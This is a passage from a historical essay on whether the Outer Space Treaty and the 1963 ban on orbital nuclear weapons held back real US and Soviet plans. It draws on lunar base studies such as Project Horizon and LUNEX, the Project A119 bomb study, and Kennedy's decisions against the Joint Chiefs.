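Buono's own claim is more directly about weapons in space. He compares the campaign against them to toppling a vending machine, which takes a series of shoves, with the Outer Space Treaty as the last. During the Senate hearings General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that psychological factors and world opinion would "exert a restraining influence" on a state considering a violation. Buono adds that opponents of space weapons drew on the treaty in later debates, including the one over SDI, Reagan's missile defence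 programme. He thinks it reasonable to speculate that without agreed principles, rivalry might have driven governments to pursue the armed space programme that the US Air Force wanted.

Wheeler's testimony is useful because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what a treaty could do. However, he also told senators that the treaty would not end American military activity in space, and he predicted greater efforts on reconnaissance satellites and anti-satellite research. He expected the treaty to make a violation embarrassing, but he still wanted to be ready for one. Buono's counterfactual is modestly worded and should be read that way, since a treaty can give opponents of a weapon something to quote without giving them enough votes to stop it.

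The political scientist James Clay Moltz (2007), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Space Security*, explains the restraint by self-interest. After an American nuclear test in July 1962 disabled at least six satellites, both superpowers began to see that they could ruin space for themselves. In *The Politics of Space Security*, Moltz argues that they gradually accepted limits on weapons in return for safe access to orbit, which they needed for reconnaissance, early warning and weather forecasting. On his account, the agreements turned what governments had learned into rules. He stresses that this was not inevitable, because distrust, poor communication or an attempt to gain an advantage could have led to confrontation. He also considers a counterfactual in which governments fail to learn and fill space with weapons until it is useless for anything else.

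This explains the ban on nuclear explosions in space better than the ban on stationing weapons there. An unexploded bomb in orbit does not release the kind of radiation that damaged satellites in 1962. Sceptics can point out that a government which knows an explosion would destroy its own satellites has a reason to avoid one with or without a treaty. Moltz answers that governments had to learn this, and that formal rules helped to preserve the lesson after relations got worse.

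### What happened when governments wanted space weapons again

If the lock-in argument is right, a treaty will hold back a government that has come to want what the treaty bans. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a new technology raises the value of being the only state with orbital weapons from 2 to 3.4. Deploying is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance alone is useless. But if breaking the treaty lowers a state's payoff by 0.5, the sole deployer gets only 2.9, and a state that trusts its rival will again prefer to hold back and get 3. That trust has to be strong, because the state will deploy if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above one in six.

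The best evidence for this comes from the ABM Treaty of 1972, signed under Nixon, which also banned missile defences based in space. Reagan wanted such defences, and his administration tried to reinterpret the treaty so that it would not cover technologies invented after 1972. But the treaty gave his opponents a legal argument for limiting these defences, and Congress was unwilling to violate it. Moltz thinks that Congress's unwillingness, together with the changes in the Soviet Union, settled the matter. President Clinton later stayed in the treaty and tried to negotiate with Russia over which defences it allowed.

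Sceptics can reply that the United States simply left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The decision hurt the United States diplomatically, but the Bush administration was willing to accept that. In 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on preventing an arms race in space by 180 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Defenders have more trouble explaining why, five years after the withdrawal, the United States had still not put any missile defences in orbit. Moltz blames technical problems and limits set by Congress. If the weapons did not appear once they were legal, the treaty may not have been what stopped them earlier. Defenders can answer that the Soviet Union no longer existed by 2002, so the weapons were much less attractive than in the 1980s, when the treaty was in force.

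The Outer Space Treaty has faced less of a test. Buono writes in *The Province of All Mankind* that restraint as a policy lasted only about a dozen years, and by the 1980s both superpowers were working on orbital weapons. In the months after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union launched a demonstration model of Skif, a platform meant to carry a laser for attacking American satellites, but it failed and fell into the Pacific. The treaty allowed lasers and interceptors, so its ban may have steered research towards them, or they may have suited the job better than nuclear weapons did.

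One American design, Edward Teller's Excalibur, came closer to what the treaty prohibits. It would have used a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers aimed at missiles, and stationing it in orbit would have put a nuclear explosive where Article IV forbids nuclear weapons. But SDI never came to fruition, as the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative* notes, so no president had to choose between Excalibur and the treaty.

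### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree about whether there was a programme to stop. Even if neither government had funded one, the treaties' defenders could still be right, because the assurance argument requires only that each government was prepared to start if the other did. Contingency plans may therefore be as informative as budgets.

They also disagree about whether the bans changed anyone's behaviour. To show that the bans did, defenders need to find a plan that a ministry shelved or altered because of one.

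Whether the bans covered anything valuable depends partly on how one measures value. Sceptics usually ask whether a state would want the weapon if its rival had none, while defenders ask whether it would want the weapon if its rival had it. In the assurance game, a state wants the weapon only if its rival has it, so a general who calls orbital bombs inferior to missiles has answered only the sceptics' question. His plan for responding to a Soviet deployment would be much better evidence.

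Finally, the two sides disagree about whether a ban survives when states regain interest in what it prohibits. Both can cite the ABM Treaty, since Congress upheld it against Reagan's plans in the 1980s and Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

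## Whether there was a military Moon programme to stop, 1958–1961

Between 1958 and 1961 the US Army and Air Force drew up plans for the kind of lunar base that the Outer Space Treaty later banned, and the Air Force also sponsored a study of exploding a nuclear device on the Moon. None of this work got beyond concept studies. The treaty cannot have stopped these plans, because the services had lost the argument for them about five years before it opened for signature. The reason they failed matters because a plan that fails for lack of money or political support may be revived if that changes.

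### The military case for a base

Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the Air Force made the best-known case for a lunar base in a speech in Washington in January 1958. According to The Space Review's *Nuking the site from orbit*, he argued that the base could retaliate for a surprise Soviet attack on the United States. Unless the Soviets destroyed it too, the base's missiles would devastate their country about 48 hours later. But Soviet rockets would need at least two days to reach the Moon, so the Soviets would have to launch them long before firing at America and would lose the advantage of surprise. Boushey added that the Moon's weak gravity made it far easier to fire a warhead from the Moon to the Earth than from the Earth to the Moon, because it took only a fifth or a sixth of the energy.

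Buono collects the objections of scientists and engineers in *The Province of All Mankind*. Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, asked why anyone would fire a missile from 240,000 miles away when no target was more than 5,000 miles from a launching site on the ground. The science writer Arthur C. Clarke thought an enemy would detect missiles from the Moon more easily and have longer to prepare for them. These are good objections to using the Moon for a first strike, but they partly miss the point for Boushey, who valued the base because it would survive an attack. Its missiles could still hit cities in retaliation, even with 48 hours' warning.

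Clarke's other objection, that a base would be extremely hard to supply, was more damaging. Boushey's energy saving applied only after a missile had been carried to the Moon. By 1960 the Navy also had a much cheaper way to survive a surprise attack. It had launched the first Polaris submarine, which could hide at sea and carried missiles accurate enough to hit a city. An article in *The Space Review* found no mention of lunar missile bases in the work of the period's leading deterrence theorists, such as Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959).

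The U.S. Air Force's *Chronology of Early Air Force Man-in-Space Activity* (1965) reports that five days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a committee of the service's Scientific Advisory Board recommended planning to reach the Moon, although it had failed to define any specific military use for occupying it. "We had no military arguments," General Bernard Schriever, whose staff wrote the service's early lunar plans, told the historian John Logsdon in a 1967 interview quoted in Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*. Schriever said people had tried to think of things to do on the Moon for national security, but nothing tangible came of it. His staff wanted a lunar goal because it would give the space programme a focus and speed up technology that had military uses elsewhere.

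### Project Horizon

The Army produced the most detailed plan. On 20 March 1959 Lieutenant General Arthur Trudeau, its head of research and development, ordered a study of a manned military outpost. His order, which opens the U.S. Army's *Proposal to Establish a Lunar Outpost* (1959), gave the outpost's purposes as surveillance of the Earth and space, communications, exploration and, "if required", military operations on the Moon. He wanted the project to have the same priority as the Manhattan Project. But he told his subordinates there was no extra money even for the study.

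They finished their report, Project Horizon, in June. It proposed landing two men in April 1965 and having a crew of twelve living in buried metal cylinders, powered by nuclear reactors, by November 1966. Six of the twelve would spend much of their time on maintenance and life support. This would take 149 launches of the Saturn, a large rocket that Wernher von Braun's team was developing for the Army. Another 64 launches would supply the outpost through 1967. The Army estimated the total cost at $6 billion over eight and a half years.

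The first 149 launches would deliver about 490,000 pounds of useful cargo, an average of 3,300 pounds each. At that rate, stocking a base with nuclear missiles as well as food, oxygen and machinery would have been a huge undertaking. The estimates were also far too optimistic. Apollo cost about $24 billion and landed twelve men for short visits, without building a base.

Horizon's planners admitted that the Moon's value for attack or defence was "a matter for conjecture", and relied much more on the importance of being first. Trudeau had warned that if Soviet forces arrived first, they could resist an American landing and try to deny Americans the use of the Moon by political means. American intelligence thought a Soviet landing was possible at any time after 1965. The assurance argument depends on this kind of fear.

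The Army also needed a reason to keep von Braun. The Pentagon had restricted it to missiles with a range of less than 200 miles, so it had little use for a team that built giant rockets. In April 1959 Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, said he intended to cancel the Saturn because it had no military justification. Logsdon describes Horizon as part of the Army's attempt to supply such a justification. After a briefing in July, the Army's leaders decided to remove the report's military content and any suggestion that the Army should run the outpost, which suggests that the base was not their real aim.

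The Army's plans for human spaceflight ended in October 1959, when President Eisenhower decided to transfer von Braun's team to NASA, the new civilian space agency. In March 1960 the commander of the Army's missile programme learned that the Secretary of Defense had sent the Army's Moon outpost study on to NASA "for such use as may be desired", as Lang (2017) recounts in *Project Horizon*. The Army never went beyond this feasibility study to the next step, a detailed development plan that would have cost $5.4 million, less than a thousandth of the price of the outpost.

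### The Air Force's observatory

The Air Force began its study, SR-183, in 1958. The study sought an economical way to set up a manned intelligence observatory on the Moon, according to Richelson's *Soldiers, Spies and the Moon* (2014). Several aircraft companies worked on it, some under Air Force contracts and some as volunteers. Boeing alone produced at least 35 reports, totalling 1,596 pages, according to The Space Review's *Boeing's early lunar base concept of 1959*.

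Edwin Hartman, a NASA official, attended the companies' briefings in March 1959 and thought they "all seemed a little fantastic". The companies had found that the Moon was a poor place for watching the Earth. Republic Aviation calculated that a telescope there with a mirror 75 to 100 centimetres wide could make out features about 300 metres across. The same telescope in a high Earth orbit would see about ten times more detail. North American Aviation thought that reliably finding a Soviet missile silo required a resolution of one metre. Since resolution improves in proportion to the width of the mirror, a telescope on the Moon would, by Republic's figures, have needed a mirror more than 200 metres wide. Boeing estimated that an observation satellite would be five to ten times cheaper than an observatory on the Moon.

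The case for observation was so weak that Republic concluded a retaliatory base was the most promising military use of the Moon, and Boeing proposed putting nuclear missiles in underground silos there. Boeing expected its programme to cost $30 billion by the end of 1967, five times the Army's figure for Horizon.

In its April 1960 summary of the work, the Air Force proposed six phases, beginning with unmanned probes in November 1964 and ending with an operational base in June 1969. The base would be underground and house 21 people on tours of seven to nine months, according to Slayton (2024), in *The Air Force once proposed bombing Earth from the Moon*. The summary also mentions a Lunar Based Earth Bombardment System, accurate to between two and five nautical miles. Slayton infers from the poor accuracy that its warheads would have been nuclear. The Air Force wanted to start on the base first,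 and thought it could safely put off a decision on such weapons for three or four years.

If Eisenhower had approved this schedule, the Air Force would have been well into the programme when the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967. Giving up a military base would then have meant abandoning years of work, which would have given the armed forces a strong reason to oppose the treaty. The Moon clauses were easy to accept in 1967 partly because two presidents had already turned down the armed forces' plans.

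### LUNEX

The Air Force tried again in 1961 with LUNEX, short for Lunar Expedition. The foreword to the U.S. Air Force's *Lunar Expedition Plan* (1961) is dated 29 May, four days after President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon. The Air Force proposed a first landing in late 1967. A 21-person underground base would follow in 1968, at a total cost of $7.5 billion, according to The Black Vault's *The Lunex Project*.

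By now the argument centred on prestige. The LUNEX plan said that landing before the Soviet Union would show that America could win future competition in technology. In a related proposal that spring, the Air Force also said an expedition would prevent the Soviet Union from exploring space alone and provide a basis for "possible" strategic capabilities. Kennedy wanted the prestige too, but he gave the job to NASA. Apollo took over the only part of the military plans that a president was willing to fund, which required neither a base nor weapons.

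### The plan to explode a bomb

A nuclear explosion on the Moon would have been a much simpler project than a base. In June 1959 the physicist Leonard Reiffel, of the Armour Research Foundation in Chicago, completed a study of such an explosion for the Air Force Special Weapons Center. Reiffel gave the study, now known as Project A119, the harmless-sounding title *A Study of Lunar Research Flights*. Carl Sagan, later a famous astronomer, worked on it.

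The study covered how a nuclear device would travel to the Moon, what observers would see when it exploded, and what instruments might learn about moonquakes, radiation and the Moon's magnetic field. It also raised the possibility that the explosion might show how nuclear weapons would perform in space warfare. But Reiffel said many years later that the main aim was to impress the world with American power. He said the Air Force dropped the idea when its leaders decided the risks outweighed the benefits.

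We should treat this explanation with some caution, because the man who led the study was recalling events decades later and did not make the decision himself. It is still plausible, because an explosion meant to win admiration could easily have caused outrage and would have given the Air Force no lasting military capability.

Others were interested in lunar explosions for science. In September 1959 Boeing's engineers suggested setting off an atomic bomb of 1 to 10 kilotons on the Moon and recording the shock waves to find out whether the Moon had a core. The 1963 test ban ruled out both kinds of explosion, so the United States and the Soviet Union had given up this option before the Outer Space Treaty.

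### Who said no, and why

Officials in the Pentagon resisted lunar bases even before NASA existed. After Sputnik, Schriever's staff proposed a five-year, $1.7 billion space plan meant to lead to a manned lunar base in the mid-1960s. Air Force headquarters approved it, but the Defense Department's senior official for space did not. In August 1958 Eisenhower gave NASA responsibility for human spaceflight. The Air Force kept commissioning studies, hoping to find a military requirement that would help it regain some of that responsibility.

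The U.S. Air Force's *The Air Force in Space, Fiscal Year 1962* (1966), an official history that was originally secret, attributes the service's disappointments to two main obstacles. One was the scepticism of senior defence officials. As late as 1962 John Rubel, York's former deputy, could not "visualise or define now a military mission for a man in space". The other was the "space for peace" policy of Eisenhower and Kennedy, under which NASA received most of the money for space. In fiscal year 1963 NASA's space budget was $3.62 billion and the Defense Department's was $1.57 billion.

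Schriever complained to senators in 1961 that the peace slogan had "inhibited" military work. For a few months he seemed to be winning the argument. The Soviet Union had just kept a cosmonaut in orbit for a day, and Senator John Stennis planned an inquiry into whether the armed forces should have a larger role. Then John Glenn orbited the Earth for NASA in February 1962, and Congress lost interest in expanding the military's role.

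York and Rubel objected because they could see no military use for what the services wanted, not because of a possible treaty. The prospect of a treaty could still have discouraged officials from funding a base, as Eisenhower had proposed to the Soviet premier in January 1958 that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes. But the policy that obstructed the Air Force was one Washington had adopted for itself, and Kennedy could have changed it without Soviet consent.

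### Whether politics mattered as much as money

Buono believes political and ethical objections hurt plans for war in space as much as cost and technical difficulty did. He argues that many people already saw space as part of humanity's future and thought governments should keep it free of war, so a country that armed it would lose support abroad. Journalists mocked the enthusiasts as "lunartics". The government also had a practical reason for restraint. It wanted other countries to accept its spy satellites, which was easier if it could present them as passive and keep them separate from anything that looked aggressive.

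Good evidence supports the political half of this claim. The Army took the military content out of Horizon because it thought the plan would be better received without it. The Air Force's historian cited "space for peace" alongside the doubts of defence officials, and he had no obvious reason to favour the policy.

The ethical half is harder to support, at least for the Moon. Most of the moral critics Buono cites were journalists, scientists and members of the public, and he does not show an official rejecting a lunar base because it would be wrong. Many of the critics also made practical objections. DuBridge feared that a base would provoke the Soviet Union, but he also thought that occupying the Moon had "not the slightest military value".

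Spy satellites were also politically awkward, and the Soviet Union denounced them as espionage, but Eisenhower and Kennedy built them because they were extremely useful. I doubt that "space for peace" would have stopped a lunar base of similar value. It seems to have worked against the base because officials saw too little military benefit to outweigh the political drawbacks. Political considerations then determined which agency would go to the Moon, which mattered a great deal because a civilian landing removed the services' best remaining argument.

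### Whether the treaty prevented a revival

The histories of these plans mention no official who wanted a military Moon base after 1961 and gave up because of a ban, as we might expect if the treaty had prevented a revival. Early in 1964 an interagency group advised President Johnson that space was not inevitably the key to military power, and that its value depended on cost and on how well weapons there compared with those on the ground. Work on lunar bases continued, but for NASA, which paid Boeing for a new study in 1963. The Air Force hoped instead to put military crews in Earth orbit.

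The American draft of 1966 supports the same conclusion. It covered only celestial bodies, so the United States was offering to give up lunar bases before the Soviet Union asked it to. A government that had revived a plan for such a base is unlikely to have opened with that offer.

Historians have found neither the full version of SR-183 nor SR-192, a follow-up study of a strategic system on the Moon. These papers might show more enthusiasm for missiles than the nine-page summary does. But they are unlikely to reveal a funded programme, because even a small base would have required hundreds of launches or a fleet of much larger rockets, and neither would have been easy to hide.

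American files also show little about what Soviet leaders wanted. In April 1963 the CIA was still unsure whether they were trying to reach the Moon first, according to a memorandum that Richelson describes. The Outer Space Treaty might have reassured Americans who shared Trudeau's fear of a Soviet base, particularly since it also forbids any country to claim territory on the Moon. But the Soviet Union never landed a cosmonaut there, so no American president had to decide whether to trust it to comply.

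## Whether orbiting nuclear bombs were worth having, 1958–1963

Nuclear bombs in orbit had more serious support in Washington than bases on the Moon. The Air Force studied them repeatedly between 1958 and 1963, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wanted to keep the right to deploy them. But the civilian officials who controlled the Pentagon's research money thought an orbital bomb would be a worse weapon than an ordinary ICBM, and they never agreed to build one. President Kennedy overruled the Joint Chiefs in October 1962, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to put such weapons in space.

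### Bombs in orbit compared with missiles

An orbital bomb would have been launched into space long before anyone meant to use it. To attack, its controllers would fire a small rocket to slow it down so that it fell out of orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* describes a report for Congress in which Robert Buchheim of the RAND Corporation, a government-funded think tank, explained the method. Bringing a bomb straight down from above its target would take far too much propellant, but Buchheim wrote that if it could descend gradually over several thousand miles, the problem became "an entirely reasonable one".

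Supporters claimed that an orbiting bomb had several advantages over an ICBM. A satellite in the right position could deliver its warhead within minutes of the order, while an ICBM took about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. Supporters also expected satellites in varied orbits to be harder to find and destroy, and to need fewer people and bases on the ground. Frank Bristow of the Los Angeles Times added that they might make an accidental war less likely. If the bombs could survive a surprise attack, a president could wait to find out whether an alarm was real before using them.

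Fast delivery matters most in a surprise attack, and survival matters most in retaliation. A satellite's movement causes problems for both uses, but especially for surprise attack. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, during which the Earth turns about 22.5 degrees beneath it. Each northbound pass therefore crosses the equator about 2,500 km west of the previous one, as does each southbound pass. As a result, a single bomb is rarely near a given target.

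Suppose a satellite passes over both poles and its bomb can steer up to 500 km to either side of its path. At Moscow's latitude the Earth is about 22,500 km around, and successive northbound passes are about 1,400 km apart. The bomb can reach 1,000 km of every 1,400 on these passes, and the same on southbound ones. On average it gets 1.4 chances a day to hit Moscow, or one every 17 hours. A government that wanted a chance every half hour would need about 34 satellites, while 34 ICBMs could all hit Moscow about half an hour after launch, at any time of day.

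The wait matters less for retaliation. A country that only wanted to punish an attacker could wait 17 hours if its satellites and the radio stations controlling them had survived. But a surprise attack needs many warheads to arrive at about the same time, and most satellites in a small fleet would be in the wrong place.

*The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* reports the main objections within the Pentagon to orbital bombs. Harold Brown, the director of research and engineering, and the Pentagon's systems analysts thought the bombs would be more expensive and less reliable than ICBMs, and much less accurate. They also expected problems with safety and with command and control.

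Orbiting bombs had fairly clear drawbacks compared with ground-based missiles. A satellite on a 90-minute orbit covers about 7.4 km of ground every second, so a braking rocket that fires one second late moves the point of impact by roughly that distance. Technicians can test and repair a missile in its silo, but in the 1960s nobody could service a bomb in orbit. Its owner would have to control it by radio during a nuclear war and stop an enemy from jamming or imitating the signal. If the satellite failed, a nuclear weapon might come down in an uninvolved country. An orbital force would also cost more, because a rocket can send a heavier warhead to another continent than it can put into orbit, and because the force needs spare satellites to cover its targets.

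Two Air Force engineers, Majors Paul Bartlett and Relf Fenley, accepted that crewed satellite bombers would cost more than aircraft or ICBMs. They replied that the ancient Egyptians had spent a large share of their national income on the pyramids, and that with a similar effort Americans "could put the pyramids into orbit". The comparison may show that the country could afford orbital bombers, but it does not show that they were a better purchase than more missiles.

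The claim about survival was also doubtful. A satellite follows a predictable path, and opponents of orbital bombs argued that interceptors could destroy the weapons, although this was not their most influential argument. An American bomb would also have been hard to hide if the Soviet Union could track objects in orbit as well as the United States could.

American intelligence reached a similar conclusion about a Soviet system. In a 1962 estimate, analysts judged that orbital weapons would remain inferior to ICBMs in accuracy, reaction time, vulnerability and targeting flexibility until the end of the decade. They thought such a system's military effectiveness "would be minimal" in the near term. But they warned that Soviet leaders might put one in orbit for propaganda, and that a developmental system could appear as early as 1965.

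The Pentagon's research directorate, DDRE (1961), had gone further in a review of missile defences. It argued that the Soviet Union could already defeat any American defence cheaply by adding decoys and extra warheads to its ordinary ICBMs, so the United States did not "need to take very seriously" more sophisticated threats such as bombs in orbit. This counts against the assurance argument, because if Soviet bombs in orbit would have added little to a threat that Americans could not stop anyway, the United States had little military reason to match them.

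### Quarles's order and the studies that continued

These doubts predated the space age. In 1946 engineers at the Douglas Aircraft Company concluded that satellites would be useful mainly for jobs such as reconnaissance, weather prediction and communications. At a RAND conference in 1949, participants pointed out that no existing rocket could lift an atomic warhead into orbit. President Eisenhower's National Security Council advised in 1955 that a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. Larger rockets soon solved the weight problem, but Eisenhower's scientific advisers still dismissed satellite bombers in a public report in 1958.

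That year two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, argued that the Pentagon should begin research on orbital bombardment immediately. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told them that the Air Force was "out of line" and forbade it to consider bombardment from satellites in its future plans. The generals objected that the Soviet Union might explore the idea, but Quarles would not change his mind. He had already made the Air Force shut a new headquarters directorate for astronautics in late 1957, as soon as it had opened, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Our Space Policy Evolved* (1962).

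Quarles's order is good evidence for the sceptics, because the Pentagon's second most senior civilian had rejected the weapon five years before the superpowers renounced it. But his reasons may not have been only military. Around that time, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which then supervised military space work, had the Air Force stop calling its satellites a "Weapons System", because ARPA's director, Roy Johnson, wanted to reduce foreign protests against American satellites flying overhead. A bomb in orbit would have given the Soviet Union a strong reason to protest against all of those satellites, including the spy satellites that Eisenhower badly wanted. *The Province of All Mankind* does not report that Quarles gave this reason, but it would explain why he objected even to planning.

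Research continued after the order because Eisenhower allowed ARPA and the armed services to do preliminary studies of space weapons. RAND worked on bombardment satellites for two years from 1958. The Air Force's missile division in Los Angeles ran studies with titles such as "Strategic Orbital System" and "Earth Satellite Weapon System". *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* also lists proposals for a crewed orbital glide bomber and for the Positive Control Bombardment System, an unmanned platform that would release a warhead towards a target on Earth.

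All of these were concept studies. Historians have found no approved programme to build an American orbital bomb, though most of the Los Angeles studies are still secret and later disclosures might show that one of them went further. The project closest to producing hardware was Dyna-Soar, a winged, piloted spacecraft that the case study groups with ideas for space bombers. In early 1963, months before the superpowers agreed on a ban, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, sent Dyna-Soar back to the Air Force for review. He thought NASA's Gemini spacecraft would achieve its objectives several years sooner and that the budget could not support both.

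Even some of the Air Force's strongest supporters did not consider orbiting bombs the first priority. The 1962 magazine article complained bitterly that the United States had approached the military use of space "on tiptoe", but it said the country first needed satellites for inspection, warning and detection, because the Soviet Union was so secretive. It said the Soviet Union's first need was for strategic weapons. If this was right, the Soviet Union would lose more from a ban than the United States would.

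### Canada's proposal and the Joint Chiefs' objections

In the spring of 1962 Canada's foreign minister surprised American negotiators in Geneva by proposing a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. Both superpowers had already expressed interest in such a ban, but only as part of "general and complete disarmament", a plan so ambitious that one official called it "pie-in-the-sky". They could support a ban within that plan without expecting to have to observe it, but to answer Canada they had to decide whether they would actually accept one.

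On 26 May, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), Kennedy asked for a position that would protect spy satellites and other secret programmes while allowing the United States to keep working for disarmament. He worried mainly that talks on disarmament and space would raise the question of whether spy satellites were legitimate. A committee from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies took on the job and became known as the NSAM 156 Committee.

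The committee first recommended firmly opposing Canada's proposal because it did not provide for inspection. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that officials also thought the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. But they did not want inspection, because foreigners who examined American spacecraft might learn about the spy satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran those satellites, was itself secret.

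The Joint Chiefs had the strongest military objections to a ban. They thought progress might soon make orbital weapons competitive with missiles on land and in submarines. They argued that a ban would hamper American military space programmes, set an unwelcome precedent for arms control without inspection, and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon secretly "with no fear of being overtaken by the United States".

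The chiefs' objection about inspection is weak evidence of how much they wanted orbital bombs, because they said the same about other weapons. In a memorandum on a general disarmament treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) insisted that only "unhampered inspection" could verify an agreement. They also believed that the United States could not accept inspection of its own satellites. If they found a ban unacceptable both with inspection and without it, they would have opposed any separate agreement, even one banning a useless weapon.

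The chiefs' other objections are better evidence that they saw some value in the weapon. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official and the committee's executive secretary, later wrote that the chiefs wanted the United States to keep the option of deploying it. But by saying that orbital weapons might soon be competitive, they conceded that these weapons were not competitive yet, and they were not about to buy any.

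The other opponents had different reasons, which did not depend on believing that bombs in orbit were useful. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would try to attach a ban on spy satellites. The Pentagon's office for international affairs was willing to accept a private understanding with Moscow, but preferred that the United States just announce its own policy.

### Kennedy's choice of a declaration

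Kennedy was ready to accept the committee's advice, but in July he asked whether it had considered a ban that each side would verify with its own intelligence. Garthoff admitted that nobody had fully examined this. Kennedy ordered a new study and asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case. He wrote that a ban in the form of a declaration "might be in our interest" if nothing better was available.

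Porteous treats this as the decisive moment, when Kennedy rejected the unanimous advice of his officials. *The Province of All Mankind* gives a less dramatic account, in which the committee disagreed and Kennedy began by asking a question. In both accounts, however, Kennedy made a ban without inspection possible.

The ban was also useful to him for a reason unrelated to the bombs' value. In August he told officials to explain the American space programme by distinguishing peaceful uses of space from aggressive ones, rather than civilian from military. Renouncing bombs in orbit, which were clearly aggressive, made it easier to present spy satellites as both military and peaceful.

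Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave the first major speech of this campaign on 5 September 1962, disowning orbital bombs. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons* reports that the White House had approved the text. Gilpatric said there was "no doubt" that either superpower could now put thermonuclear weapons in orbit, so he was presenting American restraint as a choice.

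The date of the speech supports the sceptics. Gilpatric renounced the weapon more than a year before the Soviet Union promised anything in return, and a government that badly wanted orbital bombs would probably have tried to trade them for a Soviet concession. But the speech was meant partly to improve the image of the American space programme, so it is not a neutral account of what the Pentagon thought. Defenders can also point to its warning that the United States would follow a Soviet deployment.

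On 2 October Kennedy approved ACDA's recommendations for a separate ban. Kaysen's *Memo to the Secretary of State* (1962), which announced the decision, records that Kennedy had first reviewed the Joint Chiefs' comments, so he knew their case when he rejected it. He asked to be told before anyone made a proposal at the United Nations or elsewhere.

### Why the Soviet Union refused and then accepted

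Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), approached the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about a ban on 17 October, the day after the Cuban missile crisis began with Kennedy learning of the Soviet missiles on the island. Gromyko and Dobrynin replied that a ban would have to come with the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia. According to an official ACDA history, the Soviet Union also wanted to prohibit all military activity in space, including spy satellites.

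This refusal does not show that Soviet leaders wanted orbital bombs. They may have been using the ban to bargain over the bases, which they cared about more. But Soviet engineers were already designing missiles that could enter orbit, so the refusal also kept open an option that some people in Moscow were pursuing.

After the crisis, State Department planners revived the idea of a ban. The Soviet Union had its own spy satellites by the summer of 1963 and had largely stopped objecting to American ones, which removed the CIA's main worry. Mexico put forward a draft treaty at the disarmament talks on 21 June. At the test-ban talks in Moscow that summer, Khrushchev told Rusk that an arrangement on orbital weapons would be useful, and the Soviet Union no longer insisted on the removal of foreign bases.

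Inspection was the last obstacle. In September a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Garthoff privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of American demands for it. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist. On 19 September Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. Porteous gives Garthoff much of the credit. Garthoff probably did speed up the agreement, but Khrushchev had already accepted the principle, so the conversation seems to have cleared up a misunderstanding rather than changed Soviet policy.

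Each government was therefore willing to do without inspection and thought the other might demand it. They could accept a ban without inspection partly because orbital bombs were poor weapons. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said in October that the arrangement assumed a fairly small number of objects in orbit, and that 100 to 500 would be reason to worry. A few hidden bombs would not have been a significant threat, as Vance later told senators, so neither side needed to be sure of finding every one.

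### The last argument over small nuclear weapons

Kennedy's senior officials on arms control settled the American position on 8 October 1963. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows that the Joint Chiefs still wanted the ban to cover "weapons of mass destruction" without mentioning nuclear weapons. General Hamlett, their representative, explained that they had wished to reserve the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit.

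It is not clear what these weapons would have been for. Wiesner understood the concern to be about anti-missile systems in orbit, which he thought unlikely. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting suggests that someone in the Pentagon wanted to leave room for nuclear anti-satellite weapons. The Pentagon saw no reason to give up more than it had to, but Paul Nitze, who spoke for it, admitted that nobody had a clear idea why it needed to keep the wording open.

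Wiesner replied that no definition could separate small weapons from large ones, because twenty small warheads could hit a city as surely as one large one. He added that if satellites with nuclear weapons for defence became legitimate, the United States would lose its only check on cheating, the small number of objects in orbit. Rusk said that everyone would understand "weapons of mass destruction" to include all nuclear weapons, and that if the United States could not say so when asked, "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". Hamlett agreed.

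The chiefs had tried to protect a category of weapon, but they named no project that the ban would stop, and their representative gave way during a single meeting. This suggests that they did not want these weapons very much. Still, the ban closed off an option that senior officers had asked to keep. The resolution and the 1967 treaty both mentioned nuclear weapons by name. According to The Space Review, when the New York Times reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning a nuclear missile defence in orbit, the State Department concluded internally that such a system would violate the treaty.

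The officials also made sure that the United States could change its position later. Kennedy did not want anything that looked like a formal agreement, partly to avoid trouble in Congress, and Rusk called a UN resolution "the bottom of the ladder of 'obligations'". According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the American statement was to leave room for reopening the question of verification and for withdrawing if necessary. One draft gave "technological advance" as a reason for a review. Rusk disliked the phrase because it seemed to imply that the United States would put a system into orbit as soon as it had developed one. Fisher answered that it referred to the possible need for better verification.

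Kennedy told a press conference the next day that the arrangement was "not an agreement". He also said the United States would not put nuclear weapons in orbit whatever the Soviet Union did. This went well beyond Gilpatric's warning, and also beyond an American policy paper on space in the State Department's records, which recommended restraint only "so long as the USSR refrains" from deploying such weapons.

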